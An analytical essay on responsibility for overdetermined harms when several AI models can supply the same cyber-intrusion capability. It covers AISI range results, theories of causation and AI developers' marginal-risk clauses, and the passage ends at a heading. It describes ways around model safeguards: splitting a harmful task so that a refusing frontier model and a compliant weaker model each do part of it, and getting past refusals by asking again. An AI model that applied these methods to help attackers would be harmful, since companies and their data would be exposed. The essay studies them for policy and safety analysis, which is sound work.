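# Overdetermined harms and responsibility when many AI models supply the same capability

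## When several AI models could supply the same dangerous help

Lawyers and philosophers call a harm overdetermined when it would still have happened if any one of its possible causes had been absent. Competition between AI developers produces such harms because companies that build general-purpose models tend to develop similar abilities within months of one another, including some that help people do damage. When a criminal uses one company's model for something a rival's model would have made just as easy, the company can argue that its model made no difference. Moral philosophers and tort lawyers have long debated whether that kind of argument is true and, if it is, whether it excuses anyone, and the same questions have recently arisen in AI policy.

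Suppose that developers A, B and C each offer a model able to carry an attacker through the same computer intrusion, from a first foothold on a company's network to control of the whole of it. The attacker picks A's model, gets in and wipes the company's records. B's model would have served, and so would C's. All three developers are suppliers, meaning developers whose models could provide the dangerous capability in question, although only A's model did any of the work on the day. (Philosophers call this pre-emption, and it differs from a case in which nobody can tell whose model the attacker used.)

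### How many suppliers there are

The example simplifies a situation that testers have already measured. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. The attack on one of these, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, also Anthropic's, averaged 16 steps. A month later, the number of suppliers AISI knew of for this intrusion had risen from one to two. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version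 of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

By the summer the list was longer. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model scheduled for open-weight release, which lets anyone download, run and modify a model's parameters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. Four publicly released closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private, had already done so, the best of them in 6 and 7 attempts out of 10. The assessment describes success on the range as "no longer exclusive to a small set of models".

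Open-weight models matter here because once copies are in circulation, their developers cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, as a company serving a closed model can. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Later estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, bases the figure in its title on the best open-weight model's performance on Epoch's own index, and Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) repeated the figure in October. In December an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, citing AISI, put the lag at 4 to 6 months,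 according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

A comparison by the evaluation company Vals suggests a smaller difference. Vals had models attack two simulated company networks. An OpenAI model available only to approved customers met about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73%. On the harder network, where the attacker had to pass from one company's systems into another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. These numbers come from Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news summary of a WIRED article, so they deserve less weight than AISI's own publications.

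The number of suppliers depends on how hard the intrusion is. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results from a tougher range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. The report leaves other companies' models for future testing, so the only known suppliers at this level come from one developer, though there may be others. The number also depends on the kind of help. Kimi K3 could sometimes complete the simulated network attack, but it was also given 41 tasks that asked for a working exploit against the code engine inside the Chrome browser. On those it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The strongest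 models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, so an attacker who needed that exploit could not have used Kimi K3 instead.

All of this evidence describes what models can do in a laboratory. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, imposes no penalty for setting off alarms, and begins after the attacker has gained access to the network. In their comparison, AISI and CAISI also switched off the American closed models' safeguards, which are measures such as refusals, monitoring and access limits that stop a model from giving dangerous help. The tests therefore support the claim that several models could carry someone through a simple intrusion, but they don't show whether each of those models would help a stranger with an ordinary account.

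### But-for cause, marginal risk and total risk

An act is a but-for cause of a harm if, with everything else unchanged, the harm would not have happened without it. In the example, A's release is not a but-for cause, because the attacker would have turned to B or C. B's and C's releases are not but-for causes either. The attacker's decision is a but-for cause. The three releases taken together are also a but-for cause if the attacker could not have caused the harm without a model.

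Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds compared with a stated baseline, and total risk is the risk from all suppliers' models together. AISI's figures from May can illustrate both if we assume, only for the sake of the example, that they carry over to a real target. Suppose an attacker has one attempt, cannot succeed without a model, and can choose between a model that succeeds 6 times in 10 and one that succeeds 3 times in 10. The attacker chooses the better model, so the total risk is 60%. Without that model the risk would be 30%, so its marginal risk is 30 percentage points. Removing the weaker model would change nothing, so its marginal risk is zero. If the weaker model improved until it matched the other, the marginal risk of each would be zero, while the total risk would still be 60%.

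Those results depend on the baseline, which here is a world containing the other supplier's model. Compared with a world with no such models, the better model adds 60 points and the weaker one adds 30. We therefore learn little from a claim that a release adds no risk unless we know the baseline.

The law also uses but-for causation. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation, and the tort most likely to matter here is negligence. The injured company would have to prove that A owed it a duty of care, that A breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable developer would, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. To decide causation, courts ordinarily begin with the but-for test, asking whether the harm would more likely than not have been avoided if the defendant had taken proper care. They apply the test to the breach,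 which may be narrower than the release itself. If A's fault was a failure to monitor its users, the court has to consider what the attacker would have done if A had monitored them and the attacker had lost access. In the example, the attacker would have opened an account with B.

### The no-difference argument

A supplier in A's position can put its defence as follows.

1. Without my model, the harm would have been as likely, or as bad.
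2. One is responsible only for the difference one makes.
3. So I am not responsible.
4. The same holds for every supplier, so no supplier is responsible.

"Responsible" can mean legally liable, morally to blame, or bound to act differently in future, and the argument may work for one of these senses and fail for another. But most people find the fourth line hard to accept in any of them. An attacker who needed help destroyed a company's records, and three firms had offered that help. If A had been the only supplier, its release would have been a but-for cause, and premise (2) would not have excused it. Under the argument, the presence of B and C, which behaved no better than A, removes A's responsibility without placing it on anyone else. A supplier could even strengthen its own defence by encouraging rivals to release similar models.

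This is why people who accept (1) often go back and doubt (2). Premise (2) also has awkward results outside the AI industry. If a second gang had been ready to attack the same company on the same night, the first gang would have made no difference either, but hardly anyone would excuse it for that reason. Defenders of (2) can reply that holding the attacker responsible is enough, or that the three suppliers are responsible as a group though none is individually. They can also say that (2) covers only responsibility for outcomes, so A can still be criticised for careless conduct whatever came of it. Each reply concedes something, and philosophers and courts have disagreed about which to accept.

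The step to (4) also requires (1) to be true of every supplier at once, which it is not when the models are unequal. In the illustration above, only the developer of the weaker model could truthfully say that its release changed nothing.

### Whether the first premise is true

Premise (1) is a factual claim, and it may be false. One reason is that some models are less reliable than others, although this matters less when the attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, five tries raise the chance of at least one success from 6 in 10 to 99%, from 3 in 10 to 83%, and from 1 in 10, Kimi K3's rate on the range, to 41%. Price need not stop an attacker from retrying. AISI puts a full-length attempt at about $85 with either of two Anthropic models and at an estimated $46 or $1.19 with the two open-weight models it tested. An alert defender might stop the attacker, because on a real network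 a failed first attempt can bring in the security staff. In that case, almost all that matters is whether the model works most of the time or only occasionally.

Safeguards also affect whether one model could have replaced another. B's model may be as capable as A's but refuse to help, or B may notice the attacker and close the account. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted some of their most capable systems for security work to approved users, according to Mediafax, and a model the attacker could never have obtained is not a substitute. Open-weight models are more likely substitutes. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in tests by UK AISI and CAISI, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

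Whether (1) is true also depends on timing. With an open-weight lag of 4 to 7 months, nobody can download an equally capable model for roughly that long after a closed developer sets a new high mark. If A's model is the first of its kind and A holds it back, the attacker may have to wait half a year, and in that time the target may have patched its systems. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. So (1) can be false of A's release in January and true of the same model by August, once C's open-weight version is out. A developer that relies on (1) should specify which capability it means, on what date, and for an attacker with what access.

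### Risk beforehand and causation afterwards

The argument also treats two questions as one, though they call for different evidence. Before a release, a developer or a regulator can ask how much risk the release would add. The answer is a forecast about many possible attackers, most of whom will never act, and tests like AISI's are suitable evidence for it. Company safety frameworks, the policies by which developers decide whether a model is safe to release, address this question. After an attack, the victim asks who caused *this* harm. Average success rates are of little use in answering that. The relevant evidence is the record of the event: which model produced the commands, whose account it ran under, and what its developer knew or could have known.

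The amount of risk a release added doesn't settle whether it caused a particular harm. A's release may have added almost no risk, since B and C were already on the market, even though A's model broke into the company's network. B may have added a great deal of risk by releasing first and without safeguards, but caused none of the harm in this case because the attacker happened to prefer A. Premise (1), as A states it, is about likelihood, so it bears directly on how much risk A's release added before the attack. It bears on what A caused only if causing a harm is the same as making it more likely or being a but-for cause of it, which is the point in dispute.

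The evidence for the second question may also be missing. If the attacker used A's service, A may hold logs of the session. But if the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own machine, its developer can't monitor that copy, and an investigator may have only a wiped network and several models that could have supplied the help.

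## Five causal patterns that are often confused

An attack that several models could have carried out can follow any of five causal patterns. They are easy to confuse because in most of them the harm would have happened even if any one supplier had been absent. They differ in who caused the harm and in what the victim would struggle to show. The examples use developers A, B and C, and the attacker who wipes a company's records.

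Multiple sufficient causes are two or more causes that operate together, each enough on its own to produce the harm. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, borrows a standard example in which two snipers shoot the same victim and both bullets pierce the heart at the same moment. Similarly, suppose an attacker wants to be sure of success and runs A's model and B's model against the network in parallel, and both send the command that wipes the records at the same instant. The records would still have been wiped if the attacker had used only one of the models. Beckers points out that neither sniper could have prevented the death, yet he regards each as clearly responsible for it.

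In pre-emption, one cause produces the harm, but a backup would have produced it if the first had not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins aiming at a dictator. One shoots and kills him, and the other sees her pull the trigger and doesn't shoot. The original attack on the company was a case of pre-emption because the attacker used A's model, while B's and C's models were available as backups but caused nothing.

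With an unidentified source, one supplier caused the harm, but nobody can prove which. In the classic legal case, two hunters fire towards a third, and nobody can tell whose gun the pellet that hit him came from. Suppose that A, B and C have all published open-weight models, and the attacker ran one of them on a machine that has since disappeared. The victim's main problem is then a lack of evidence. The harm may still have depended on one party's act, since the hunter whose pellet struck was a but-for cause if the other hunter's shot missed. But if the attacker could easily have switched models, the victim also faces a second problem, because no supplier was a but-for cause.

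In a combination, the harm requires contributions from two or more parties. The attacker might need A's model to get into the network and B's model to destroy the records, because A's model refuses to destroy them and B's isn't good enough to get in. If neither model has a substitute, each is a but-for cause, and neither developer can use the no-difference argument. If C's model could also have got the attacker into the network, A's model would no longer be a but-for cause, though B's still would be.

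The last pattern is the threshold, where contributions add up, the harm occurs once they reach a certain level, and there are more than enough to reach it. Voting is the usual example. If a motion needs six votes and gets nine, no single supporter changed the result, and none could have passed it alone. Suppose that 10,000 fake orders in an hour will crash the company's ordering system, and the attacker gets 5,000 from each of the three models. Any two models would have been enough, so no supplier is a but-for cause. Each still passes the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm. A's 5,000 orders, for example, were needed to make A's and B's together sufficient. If A's model had instead produced 9,000 orders and the others 3,000 each, only A's would have been a but-for cause.

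In the table below, dependence is missing when the harm would still have happened no matter which single supplier was removed, and proof is missing when no one can tell from the evidence whose model the attacker used.

| Pattern | Is any supplier a but-for cause? | Is any supplier a cause at all? | What is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sufficient causes | No | Yes, each one whose model completed the attack | Dependence |
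| Pre-emption | No | Yes, but only the one whose model the attacker used | Dependence |
| Unidentified source | Only if the attacker had no substitute | Yes, one of them | Proof, and often dependence as well |
| Combination | Yes, each one that has no substitute | Yes, each one whose model did part of the work | Neither, unless there are substitutes |
| Threshold | Usually not, though a large contributor may be | Yes, each contributor, under the NESS test | Dependence |

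The third column covers only causal contribution. Whether a supplier should pay for a harm it helped to cause is a separate question. *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright, 2001) criticises American legal terms such as "legal cause" for conflating the two.

### Which patterns are likely to be common

When several models could each complete an attack, most misuse is probably a case of pre-emption or of an unidentified source. An attacker who has one capable model has little reason to use another, and even if an attacker runs two in parallel, one will usually finish first. The source is unidentified when the records don't show which model completed the attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one reason why they might not: when several AI agents share a task, the reasoning and decisions are spread across them, and no single record covers all of it.

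"Most" is an educated guess, because it rests on an argument about attackers' incentives rather than a count of incidents. The argument is weakest for fraud and propaganda, where volume matters and an attacker may use every account available, which makes thresholds more likely. Attackers can also change models partway through. If A closes the attacker's account after the first foothold and B's model completes the attack, both models contributed, even if B's could have done everything from the start.

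In a case of pre-emption, A's model can have caused the harm even though no supplier was a but-for cause. The same is true when the source is unidentified and the attacker had substitutes, except that the supplier who caused the harm can't be named. This reasoning doesn't depend on how common each pattern is.

### Combining models that are each safe alone

Combining models becomes attractive when the most capable models refuse to help and the models that do help are less capable. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They paired a frontier model, which usually refused harmful requests, with a weaker open model, which usually complied but often did the job badly. The frontier model handled the difficult but innocent-looking parts of the task, and the weaker model handled the harmful part. A person decided how to divide the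 work in two of the four tasks, and the weaker model came up with the harmless subtasks in the other two.

Jones and colleagues measured how well each model did when it attempted the whole task at once and when it worked through both parts by itself. Any further gain from pairing two models therefore came from the second model and not just from splitting up the task.

One of the largest gains came in a task to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Across 300 test cases, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and Meta's Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time at best. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. In a second task, to produce nude images of people in unrealistic settings, neither image model got above 2% alone, while the pair reached 30%. Gains were smaller for hacking scripts, where the best pair succeeded about 22% of the time and the better of its two models 11%.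 The fourth task was to write tweets that would turn people against a politician, and the pair beat either model alone in every setting. However, GPT-4 simulated the people in that task and also graded the code, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large gaps.

These results fit the combination pattern only in part. With Llama 2 70B, almost every success needed a second model. Mistral 7B, another weaker model, wrote flawed code 24% of the time on its own and 50% of the time with help from Opus, so some of that pair's successes would probably have happened without Opus. Either model in a pair could also be replaced. Llama 2 70B did nearly as well with each of the two smaller Claude 3 models (39%) as with Opus, and an attacker who lost access to Llama could have switched to Mistral and done slightly better. The attacker needed a frontier model to get such high rates, but not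 any particular one, which shows that a whole class of models can be a but-for cause of a harm even when no single model in the class is.

Jones and colleagues did not try very hard to jailbreak the frontier models, and they accept that a better jailbreak might have beaten some of their combinations, in which case one model would have been enough. The weaker models have since improved, and an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 can sometimes complete a simulated network intrusion alone. For an intrusion that easy, an attacker no longer needs to combine a capable model with a compliant one, so the case is more likely to be one of pre-emption. Attackers may still use combinations for harder attacks that only the best-guarded models can manage.

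Later research has mostly shifted to systems whose parts interact without an attacker assigning each one a task. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that individually well-behaved models can together produce results that testing each one alone would miss. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) studies harmless skills that combine to produce harmful behaviour within a single agent, and finds that how often this happens depends on the underlying model. Neither paper bears directly on how to divide responsibility between rival developers, but both give reasons to doubt that a developer can establish its model's contribution by testing it alone.

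### Why pre-emption defeats the simple theory of causation

Pre-emption matters so much to the no-difference argument because one of the most natural theories of causation, the simple counterfactual theory, gets it wrong. On this theory, but-for causes are the only causes. Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, give the example of a glass that shatters when someone strikes it. The blow caused the shattering because the glass would have stayed whole without it. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that we decide what would have happened by imagining a world as much like ours as possible but without the first event. We keep history the same until just before the event, make a small change that removes it, and let events continue from there.

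If we remove the attacker's use of A's model in this way, the attacker opens an account with B and the company loses its records anyway. On the simple theory, A's model therefore did not cause the loss, and neither did B's, since it never ran. This implies that the commands that deleted the records did not cause their deletion, which is very hard to believe.

In 1973, Lewis proposed a solution to this problem by defining causation as a *chain* of dependence. The dictator's death does not depend on the first assassin taking aim, because the second assassin would have fired if she hadn't. But the bullet in the air depends on her taking aim, and the death depends on that bullet, because by then the second assassin has decided not to shoot. Two steps of dependence therefore connect her to the death, and no such chain connects the second assassin to it.

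The solution works less well in the attacker's case, because the account with B remains available until the records are gone. If A's model had failed at any step, even the last, the attacker could have turned to B then, so the loss does not depend on any of the steps. The case resembles what philosophers call late pre-emption, in which the backup remains available until the effect occurs. In their usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle had been. If Suzy's rock had vanished in mid-air, Billy's would have broken the bottle. The shattering therefore does not depend on the flight of Suzy's rock, as Lewis's chain of dependence requires.

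The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two further attempts by Lewis to deal with such cases. In 1986 he suggested comparing Suzy's throw with an identical one made when Billy is absent. Without Billy, the shattering depends on her throw, and since the process from throw to shattering is the same in both cases, her throw counts as a cause in both. We could likewise compare the attacker's session on A's model with an identical session in a world that has no rival models. But the method gives the wrong answer when a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" together and the soldiers obey only the major because he outranks the sergeant. If the sergeant had shouted alone, the soldiers would have advanced on his order, so the comparison makes his shout a cause too.

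Lewis's 2000 theory replaced dependence with influence. One event influences another if changing whether, when or how the first happens would change whether, when or how the second happens. If A's model had issued slightly different commands, it would have wiped the records differently, but small changes to B's idle model would have altered nothing. A popular alternative uses causal models and holds the backup fixed at what it actually did. If A's model had not run, *and B's had still stayed idle*, the records would have survived.

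Simultaneous causes are harder. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgement about them and that they make poor tests of a theory, but Beckers treats the two snipers as an easy case. A causal model can count both snipers as causes, but only if we suppose, when judging one, that the other did not fire. That supposition is false, unlike the earlier one that B's model stayed idle.

Philosophers have not settled on one of these repairs. In *Causation*, Paul and Hall compare the leading theories by testing them on problem cases. Kistler observes in *The Landscape of Causation* that this method leaves open the possibility that some of our intuitions about causes are mistaken. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the strategy counterfactual theories use to handle overdetermination and pre-emption gives wrong results in other cases, such as double prevention, where an event helps to bring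 something about by stopping whatever would have prevented it. In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) doubts that there is a single causal relation for a theory to capture.

Most of this disagreement is about how to explain the verdict that A's model caused the loss and B's did not. The verdict itself is much less controversial, though some philosophers reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert Northcott, who argues that pre-emption is no reason to stop identifying causation with counterfactual dependence. A developer that denies causing the harm needs an argument like his, because it isn't enough to point out that B's model was available.

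### Describing the harm more finely

Another response to pre-emption is to describe the effect more exactly. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered a moment later, and if we count that as a different shattering, the actual one depended on her throw. Lewis rejected this as a general policy because it produces too many causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, eating dinner affects when and how the victim dies, but we would not usually say that dinner killed him. Under this policy, a firewall that delayed the attacker by an hour would also count as a cause of the wipe. Jonathan Bennett's example of a forest fire suggests a better description. If rain in December delays a fire from January to February, the rain caused the delay but not the fire.

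The same is true when A's model brings a loss forward. Suppose the company backs up its records every Tuesday night. The attacker uses A's model on Tuesday afternoon and destroys a week's work. With B's model, which takes longer to set up, the attacker would have struck on Wednesday afternoon and destroyed less than a day's work. The company would have lost some records either way, but A is a but-for cause of most of the loss it actually suffered.

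The manner of the attack can matter in the same way. If A's model deletes files permanently and B's would have locked them with a code that the company could break, the permanence of the loss depends on A. Other details, such as the order in which the files disappeared, make no difference to the victim. If we include these in the description of the harm, every supplier becomes a but-for cause of some detail that no one would seek compensation for. A sensible test is whether the company would have been better off if the attacker had used the other model.

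Contributions beyond a threshold can still add to the harm. I described the ordering system's crash as all-or-nothing. But if every 5,000 fake orders beyond the first 10,000 keep the system down for another hour, removing any one of the three models would have shortened the outage by an hour. Each supplier is then a but-for cause of an hour of the outage, even though none is a but-for cause of the crash.

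When an attacker has many targets, the choice of model can change which targets are harmed as well as how many. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt on each of 100 companies, using a model that succeeds 60% of the time, and would otherwise have used one that succeeds 30% of the time. The better model adds 30 victims on average, but some of the weaker model's victims might have been different companies. If the two models' successes are independent, then on average 42 of the 60 victims would have escaped had the attacker used the weaker model (60 × 70%), while 12 of the 40 companies that escaped would have become victims (40 × 30%).

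If the second model improves until it also succeeds 60% of the time, the expected number of victims is the same with either model, so the developer of the first can truthfully claim that its release added no risk. Yet on the same assumption, 24 of the 60 victims would have escaped if the attacker had used the other model, and 24 other companies would have been harmed. The first model was a but-for cause of the harm to those 24 victims, although none of them could prove that it was one of the 24. This assumes that there is a fact about how each attempt with the other model would have gone. If success is pure chance, we can say only that each victim would have had a 40% chance of escaping.

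## The claim that one more model adds little risk

Several AI companies have written a form of this claim into their safety frameworks. They reason that a company can relax its safeguards without making the world noticeably less safe if a rival already offers an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted thirteen organisations with published frameworks. At least six of them compared their models' risk with that of competitors' models, openly or by implication.

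### The clauses of 2025

The marginal risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) says that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's post announcing the new version, summarizes this as "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to that line.

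OpenAI also considers rivals' models in its routine decisions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models, which it assesses from "any public evidence" of their safeguards. This standard is looser than rigorous confirmation, and OpenAI doesn't pair it with a requirement to stay more protective than the rival.

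Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, opened with a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. But a later clause said that if another developer passed one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent measures, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, noted in a 2025 report that Anthropic had also committed to staying more conservative than the other developer. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed such a step only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a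 global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic introduced the broader clause in October 2024.

In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta built the comparison into its definition of danger by basing thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This applies the but-for test to a forecast. Read literally, it means that only the first developer to release a dangerous capability can cross the threshold. Once two interchangeable models are available, neither would count as critical, however high the total risk. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice, so the company may read it less literally.

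The remaining three companies were vaguer. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September, but may still reduce the security around a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon's phrase "existing tools" might include other companies' models. Of the six companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic gave reasons in any detail.

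### The policies in late 2026

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. The policy no longer includes the clause about lowering safeguards or the promise it qualified, which was to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

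If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, it may now justify going ahead partly on the ground that its own models add relatively little. Its published risk report must then set out what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison with them affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight powers. Anthropic also promises to admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total.

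The new policy is stricter than the old one in some respects. For help with known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its present protections or better ones whatever its competitors do, whereas the clause in version 2.2 would have let it weaken them. In an appendix, Anthropic also commits to doing more depending on where its competitors stand. If it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed them. A single competitor with weak safeguards would therefore release Anthropic from the commitment to match the others. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause even where the policy doesn't require it.

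None of the four capability thresholds in version 3.4 is specifically about computer intrusion, so the policy does not directly cover the case of developer A and its attacker.

GovAI welcomed the candour with reservations. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

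OpenAI's position is less settled. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds partly drafted in 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still using the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. No news coverage had reported a replacement by the start of December, so the April 2025 clause is probably still in force.

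OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, now applies alongside that policy. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The framework also measures one tier of help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, a baseline that rivals' releases can't change. OpenAI therefore has one policy that lets it respond to a weaker rival and another whose limit doesn't obviously move when rivals do, although OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable.

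### Why companies want the option

The case for these clauses is clearest from A's side. Suppose A's model refuses to help with intrusions and A closes the accounts of people who keep trying, while B's equally capable model helps anyone. An attacker whom A turns away can go to B. A's safeguards then protect few people, yet A still pays for them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a compute overhead of about 20%. Safeguards also take time to build, and they can turn away legitimate users such as security staff testing their own networks. A might reasonably prefer to spend the money on something that makes more difference.

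Anthropic's newer argument is that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's models adding little risk. Even if they added a lot, stopping might make matters worse, depending on how much good the company does by staying in the lead.

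Both reasons have some force, but companies have an interest in overstating how much being careful would hurt them. Williams and colleagues point out that a good safety record can attract customers and staff, prepare a company for future regulation and protect its reputation after an incident. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 also suggests that competition doesn't always stop companies from being careful. The company tightened its safeguards and, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, paused work on its most powerful models in September despite the commercial cost.

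Williams and colleagues also remark that no aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison works better for accidents than for misuse. Poor maintenance at one airline endangers its passengers regardless of how often other airlines crash, but an attacker whom A refuses may be able to do the same damage with B's model. Williams and colleagues mention a closer parallel in biosecurity, where one more laboratory starting work on a virus that several already hold may add fairly little risk. They note that those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, which AI developers lack.

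### What a company would have to verify

To use the argument honestly, a company must show that the rival's model has reached the dangerous level of capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues think each of these is hard to show, and they found that the frameworks didn't explain how companies would do it.

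Even a developer can find it difficult to judge how capable its own model is. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company knows less about a rival's model and may have to rely on press releases and published test results. These can exaggerate what the model does, and the tests may not be comparable. The difficulty is greatest with closed models, because anyone can examine an open-weight one, though developers have occasionally tested each other's models.

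Safeguards are even harder to compare. A rival may keep some confidential for security or commercial reasons, and an outsider who questions the model sees only part of what protects it. If B scans conversations overnight and bans abusive customers the next day, a tester who gets one harmful answer could wrongly conclude that B has no safeguards. Two companies may also reach the same level of protection by different methods. According to Williams and colleagues, companies appear to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

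If A overestimates B's capabilities or underestimates B's safeguards, A will wrongly think it has grounds for relaxing its own safeguards. A company under commercial pressure may also be more willing to believe evidence for relaxing safeguards, because doing so would save it money.

The effect on total risk depends on the kind of harm, and it is the hardest to establish because a company needs to know what attackers and ordinary users would do after the change. The company also has to decide how much extra risk is "meaningful", or "small" in Anthropic's older wording, and neither company gave a figure.

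### When the risk of misuse would stay level

Suppose B's model is as capable as A's but has weaker safeguards, and A weakens its own to match. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for the risk of misuse to stay the same, though they don't claim the list is complete. Attackers must know about B's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from having both models.

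Williams and colleagues rate the condition about knowledge as questionable. B may be an obscure company, or nobody may have published that its model can carry out an intrusion. An attacker might then try A's famous model, be refused, and never learn that B's would have helped. This attacker would succeed if A relaxed its safeguards. OpenAI's promise of a public announcement creates another problem. In explaining why it was lowering its safeguards, OpenAI could tell attackers that another company's model was both dangerous and poorly protected, which might make the condition true even if it had been false before.

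They also question whether switching is easy, although they think it probably is in most cases. Models differ in how much computing power they need and how much work it takes to connect them to other software, and moving from a closed service to an open-weight model may be especially demanding. Open-weight models are the most likely substitutes, but they may also be the hardest for an attacker with little technical skill to set up. An attacker who already uses A's model for ordinary work would find it easier to keep using it.

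Williams and colleagues think the condition that attackers gain nothing from using both models is unlikely to hold. They cite experiments by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which pairs of models succeeded where each model alone mostly failed. If A's model is better at getting into a network and B's is better at moving through it undetected, relaxing A's safeguards gives the attacker a combination that B alone could not supply. But if B's model can reliably complete an intrusion by itself, a second model may add very little.

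All three conditions also presuppose that the two models are equally capable. If A's model succeeds twice as often as B's, removing its safeguards gives attackers a better tool, even if they all know about B's model and could switch to it in a minute.

### Whether refused attackers switch

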